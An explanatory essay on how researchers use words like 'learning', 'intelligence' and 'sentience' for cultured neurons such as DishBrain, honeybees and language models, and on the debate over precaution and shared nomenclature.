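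The 2025 review by Kagan and colleagues describes the Pong experiment without calling the neurons sentient. It puts "learned" in quotation marks when explaining how the cells came to hit the ball, which signals caution without specifying what kind. Elsewhere it uses "learning" without quotation marks, for instance for cultures that improved at Pong after receiving anti-seizure drugs. It sets one condition for learning, which is that the system must get feedback on the results of its actions. The review has "intelligence" in its title but neither defines the word nor marks its usage as empirical or nominally qualitative.

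Accounts of the field's name also leave "intelligence" unexplained. According to *Starting a Synthetic Biological Intelligence Lab from Scratch* (2024), a tutorial that Kagan co-wrote, synthetic biological intelligence aims to assess how cultured neurons process information and "to elicit emergent intelligent behaviors". This description makes intelligent behavior a goal without explaining how to tell whether a culture is intelligent.

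Patel and colleagues use the word "sentience" again in their review, which recommends monitoring to detect "signatures of sentience" as neural cultures grow more complex. They must mean the felt sense, or something close to it, because the cultures of 2022 were already sentient by the DishBrain paper's definition. Kagan thus coauthored papers using the word in both senses within three years. The later passage has no definition or label, though he and his coauthors had designed a label for this kind of sentence.

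A May 2026 preprint, *Embodied Neurocomputation*, comes closest to what they asked for. In it, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, including Kagan, had cultured neurons steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. They tried about 1,300 ways of encoding the signals and found 12 with which the cultures consistently improved. They defined learning as "driving BNN [biological neural network] adaptations to improve measurable task-oriented performance" and tested for it by checking whether the agent's moves matched the signals more closely over five episodes. With the best settings, the match improved, while chips without neurons showed almost no change.

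The cultures improved only from the third episode, after several two-minute rests, which might mean that something lasted in them from one episode to the next. Zhou and colleagues are equally careful here, and decline to call this "memory" because the term is "not yet formally defined" in their framework. This is in effect an empirical usage, properly tied to a measurement, though they do not call it "empirical" or mention the nomenclature project in the main text.

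Their definition of learning would be hard to use in a shared guide, however. They reserve "learning" for living neurons and call the algorithmic optimisation of artificial networks "training", yet they write of the "learning dynamics" of both biological and artificial networks. They also compare their cultures with a deep Q-network, a standard program that improves through trial and error. The cultures scored about 1.25 times as high as the program over the five episodes, with the same number of moves to practise on. By the strict definition only the neurons had learned, even though both had improved at the same task.

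## Whether one vocabulary can serve cells, animals and machines

If neurons and a computer program both improve at the same task, applying the word "learn" only to the neurons needs some justification. Rouleau and Levin objected to distinctions of this kind in 2023. They argue for common terms using two ideas from the philosophy of mind. A function is multiply realisable if different systems can perform it in different ways, and substrate-independent if it needs no particular material. Computation is both, since silicon chips and living cells can carry out the same logical operation. They think cognition also has both properties, and that sentience probably does.

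The best example in Kagan's call for a shared nomenclature is the inconsistent use of the word "learning". Scientists use it when an animal changes its responses because of what has happened to it before, but many of them call the same change in a slime mould "adaptation", even if the measurements look alike. Yet immunologists speak freely of "memory" in immune cells. A biologist who searches for work on learning will therefore miss results that somebody else described as adaptation.

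The argument works well for learning, which is a change in what a system does. It is weaker for sentience, by which Rouleau and Levin mean felt experience. If two systems produce the same behaviour by different means, one might have experiences and the other none. Rouleau and Levin grant that experience may not accompany every movement, but they still recommend judging by behaviour, because people already judge each other that way and have nothing better. They add that human intuition is a poor guide to unfamiliar minds, since people are only moderately good at recognising intelligence, and only in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds.

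Kagan had a more practical reason for wanting common terms. In New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, an interview that preceded the 2024 call, he said it was "almost impossible" to discuss the technology while nobody agreed on what the words meant. He wanted to settle the language before looking for markers of consciousness or making ethical rules. He thought this should be possible in theory, but said of the practice, "well, we'll see".

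### Doing and experiencing

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks that "intelligence" and "consciousness", two of the words on Kagan's list, mean very different things. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he adopts Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and treats it as what a system can do. He considers a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. In principle a system could have either without the other, though in practice they may be connected. For example, a creature probably cannot feel regret unless it can compare one course of action with another.

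Seth avoids the word "sentience" because it invites confusion, and cites the DishBrain papers, which use it to mean mere responsiveness. Other words become misleading when people apply them to a different kind of system. People say that a language model "hallucinates" when it produces falsehoods, but in humans a hallucination is a change in perceptual experience, so the word implies that the model has experiences. Seth prefers "confabulates", which in humans means making things up without realising it.

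Seth also suspects that only living things can be conscious, because experience may depend on processes that keep an organism alive, such as metabolism. Functionalists think the right organisation would be enough in any material. The paper *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a physical difference between a simulation and a living process does not by itself show that consciousness requires biology. Both sides can still use Seth's definition of consciousness, because it leaves open which systems are conscious. This brings the definition close to the theory-agnostic standard that Kagan and colleagues wanted.

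Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology, makes being alive part of the definitions. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* defines intelligence as an organism's ability to learn, solve problems and adapt its behaviour, and sentience as its capacity for "valenced responses", which favour beneficial conditions over harmful ones. Both come in degrees. A bacterium that swims towards nutrients and away from toxins has minimal sentience, an insect has basic sentience, and birds and mammals have emotions. Dodig-Crnkovic explains that words like "sentience" and "experience" refer only to functional regulation when applied to the simplest organisms, and do not imply that a single cell experiences things as humans do.

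A graded scale suits the gradual evolution of nervous systems, but here the meaning of "sentience" changes along the scale, from responding at the bottom to feeling at the top. The definition also mentions "meaningful experiences of preference", which is hard to reconcile with the explanation about single cells. A reader who sees "minimal sentience" beside "bacteria" in a table could be misled in the same way as a reader of the DishBrain title.

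*Intelligence across humans and machines* also proposes a single definition for people and computers, roughly the ability to process information so as to adapt as well as possible to an environment. The paper then divides intelligence into several kinds, including formal and semantic intelligence, because a model of human abilities is hard to apply to machines. The general term works for both people and computers, but measuring intelligence requires the narrower ones.

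### A neuron culture, a honeybee and a language model

Applying the disputed words to three very different systems shows where the disagreements come from. A honeybee is a good comparison for DishBrain because they have similar numbers of neurons. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, the Asilomar Conference's September 2026 report of a meeting of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates, compares a bee's brain to an organoid of one to two million neurons. A DishBrain culture had about 800,000 cells.

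| Term | DishBrain culture | Honeybee | Large language model | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Yes, within a session | Yes | Yes, in training | Mostly evidence |
| Intelligence | Very limited | Yes | Yes, unless only organisms qualify | Mostly the definition |
| Sentience (responsive sense) | Yes | Yes | Depends on what counts as sensing | The definition |
| Sentience (felt sense) | Unlikely | Possible | Disputed | Evidence that nobody yet has |

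If two people could agree on every measurement and still give different answers, they are disagreeing about the definition.

Researchers would have little to disagree about over learning once they agreed on how long an improvement must last. Bees remember complex foraging routes. DishBrain cultures played better later in a session, and a failed replication would count against the claim that they learned. A language model improves during training, when a program adjusts the numbers that determine its output. Those numbers usually stay fixed while people use the model, though it can pick up a new task from examples in a prompt. The definition matters only if someone reserves "learning" for living neurons, as Zhou and colleagues did.

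Whether a system counts as intelligent depends heavily on the definition. A language model does well by Legg and Hutter's definition because it can handle many kinds of tasks, while the evidence for a DishBrain culture comes from one game. By Dodig-Crnkovic's definition, a language model has no intelligence because it is not an organism, while a fungus that adjusts its growth to the supply of nutrients has some. No test result could change that ranking, so it is of little use for judging what language models can do. The DishBrain culture is a doubtful case under this definition, since a layer of neurons on a chip is alive but is not an organism in the usual sense.

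Language models are the hard case for the responsive sense of "sentience". The DishBrain team's definition requires sensory impressions. The cultures received electrical pulses from a computer, and anyone who accepts those as sensory impressions needs a reason to reject text, though some people would say that a program that receives text has no sensory impressions. A model that runs code, reads the result and tries again fits the definition better than one that only answers questions. An engineer and a neuroscientist could know exactly how the cultures and the language model work and still disagree about whether either of them senses anything.

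The felt sense differs in that its meaning is clear enough but the evidence is missing. According to the Asilomar report, current organoids are unlikely to be conscious. They lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that consciousness in mammals seems to require, and they have no sense organs, no means of acting on the world and no internal environment to regulate. Some of these reasons apply less well to DishBrain, whose electrodes gave its neurons a crude form of input and output, though a flat culture is also much less like a brain than an organoid is. The number of neurons is not a good test, because scientists increasingly regard honeybees as potentially sentient, a trend the report cites, even though some organoids have more neurons.

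Behaviour is not a good test for every system. Rouleau and Levin want observers to ignore what a system is made of and where it came from, and to judge it by its responses. By that rule, a language model that describes pain in fluent English might seem a better candidate for sentience than a bee. But the model learned from the writing of people who had felt pain, which explains the description whether or not the model feels anything. A bee's reaction to an injury can't be explained that way. Taking a system's history into account is ordinary caution about evidence and requires no prejudice against silicon. People can therefore use one definition of felt sentience for cells, animals and machines, but they will need different tests for it.

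### Whether research should wait for agreement

Most of the moral concern about DishBrain involves the felt sense. When Undark (2025) asked the philosopher Matthew Owen which studies had led people to wonder whether organoids might become conscious, he began with DishBrain, although it is not an organoid. He called the report of it alarming, then discussed the team's choice of words. Seth warns that conscious machines could suffer without anyone recognising it, and that caring for machines that only seem conscious would divert concern from people and animals.

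In a 2023 paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, Milford and colleagues argued for precaution based on the DishBrain team's own theory. Friston and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms have proposed that rising uncertainty feels unpleasant and falling uncertainty feels pleasant, at least in a sufficiently complex system. If they are right, a more advanced DishBrain might find the noise after a missed ball unpleasant. Milford and colleagues doubted that the existing cultures were conscious, because they had roughly a million neurons, compared with almost 100 billion in a human brain, but thought later versions "very possibly may be" conscious.

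They then considered four conditions for suffering set out by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. A system must be conscious, experience its states as its own, have preferences that can be frustrated, and be unable to distance itself from the resulting bad feeling. They found no clear evidence that DishBrain met these conditions, but they also found nothing in the team's theory to rule it out. They called for scientists to agree on what consciousness is and how to measure it, and for research like DishBrain to be "strictly curtailed" until then. They wanted limits on the number and type of neurons, the uses of the cultures and the length of the experiments.

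This argument depends on the theory of feeling behind it. If surprise feels bad, silence after a miss might even feel worse than noise, since silence raised the neurons' entropy more. But Milford and colleagues need only a reasonable chance that the theory is true, and the DishBrain team can hardly dismiss a theory so close to its own.

Kagan had already opposed a precautionary approach to organoids in March 2022, in a commentary on another group's proposals. *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (Kagan, Duc and colleagues, 2022) argued that without evidence of consciousness in current organoids, banning useful research would be undesirable and perhaps unethical. Kagan told New Atlas that consciousness in Cortical Labs' systems was "very unlikely", and that the systems could help to show which proposed markers of consciousness were any good. *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations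 of Morally Relevant States* (Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues, 2024) developed this idea into a programme of repeated building and testing.

Kagan's main example was neural criticality, a state in which a network's activity sits on the boundary between order and chaos. Some researchers had proposed it as a marker of consciousness. Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues (2023), in *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation*, studied it in cultures that played a simplified game. Kagan said the cultures showed it very strongly, but for the more basic reason that criticality arises when a complex system receives structured information.

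The experiment is good evidence that criticality can arise in a very simple network. It counts against criticality as a marker of consciousness only if the cultures were not conscious. Kagan had other reasons to believe they were not, but the experiment did not test this. Someone confident in the marker could take the same result as a sign that the cultures were conscious. Such tests are most useful when nearly everyone already agrees on whether the system is conscious, and they will become less useful as the cultures grow more complex and that agreement weakens.

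Kagan also doubted that a finding of consciousness would end the research. People already experiment on animals that he believes have some consciousness, and he thought testing on a slightly aware cell culture might be worthwhile if it led to a cure for dementia. A shared definition would therefore not settle what researchers may do, though it would help people understand the tradeoffs.

Kagan and the advocates of precaution both want agreement on terms and measures, but they differ about what should happen until then. That difference matters because no guide had been published by December 2026. Milford and colleagues' proposal would still have limits in place, while Kagan's lets the work continue as the cultures become more capable. Restricting only the larger and longer-lived cultures would be a reasonable compromise, since they are the most likely to raise the problem and the simpler ones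 could still be used to test markers.

### Other remedies

In *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, Nestor and Wilson (2025) want researchers to stop calling their field "organoid intelligence" rather than try to define the term. They fear that the name will lead to regulation based on speculation, and cite Chile, where they think exaggerated claims about mind-reading devices contributed to hasty constitutional protection for "neurorights".

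Nestor and Wilson also say that equating organised neural activity with sentience is a category mistake. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example was a visitor who sees a university's colleges and libraries and asks where the university is. But much of Nestor and Wilson's case concerns what organoids lack, such as structured connections and an exchange of signals with the outside world. If adding these could make an organoid sentient, then calling today's organoids sentient is a claim without enough evidence rather than a category mistake. Their advice is still sensible for naming a field, since the name should not assume the result its members are looking for, but it does not help a researcher decide what to call an improvement at Pong.

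Lawyers and ethicists can often replace a disputed word with a description. *Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, a paper on legal questions, distinguishes between experience that is neither good nor bad, experience that includes pain or pleasure, and more developed cognitive abilities. It uses "sentience" only for the capacity to feel things as good or bad. These distinctions matter in law because an organoid that could see a colour but never suffer might have no welfare to protect. The Sentience Institute likewise suggested in 2021 that several terms might work better than one, although it preferred "artificial sentience" in general.

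Prahl and Li (2025) reviewed terms for combinations of living things and machines in *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface*. They collected 60 definitions and scored each one for whether the human or the machine leads, how closely the two are connected, and whether the tone is positive or negative. They found that "Hybrid-AI" technically means a program that combines symbolic reasoning with methods such as neural networks, but many people use it for humans and AI working together. They ask authors to say which meaning they intend, much as Kagan and colleagues ask authors to label a usage as empirical or nominally qualitative.

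Two people scored the definitions separately and agreed on 87% to 92% of them, depending on the scale. The 2024 call reports no such check on its own labels, and one would be worth doing. The scales also do not fit every system. DishBrain's neurons and electrodes are closely connected, but the cells that move the paddle are neither a human operator nor a machine, so it is unclear how to score whether the human or the machine leads.

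The Asilomar report focuses more on publicity. It gives a claim to have created sentience in organoids as an example of overstatement that damages the whole field's credibility. The passage does not name DishBrain or any other experiment. The participants discussed whether an oversight body should issue guidance on how scientists describe their work, and whether journal editors should review the wording of abstracts and press releases. Journals could also help correct misleading coverage after publication.

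These measures would cover titles and press releases, where the word "sentience" caused the most trouble in 2022. Editors would still need a standard for judging titles, and a shared nomenclature could provide one, but neither exists yet. The report recommends spending two to three years on a first working draft of guidelines. Most of the participants' working groups preferred guidance to binding rules.
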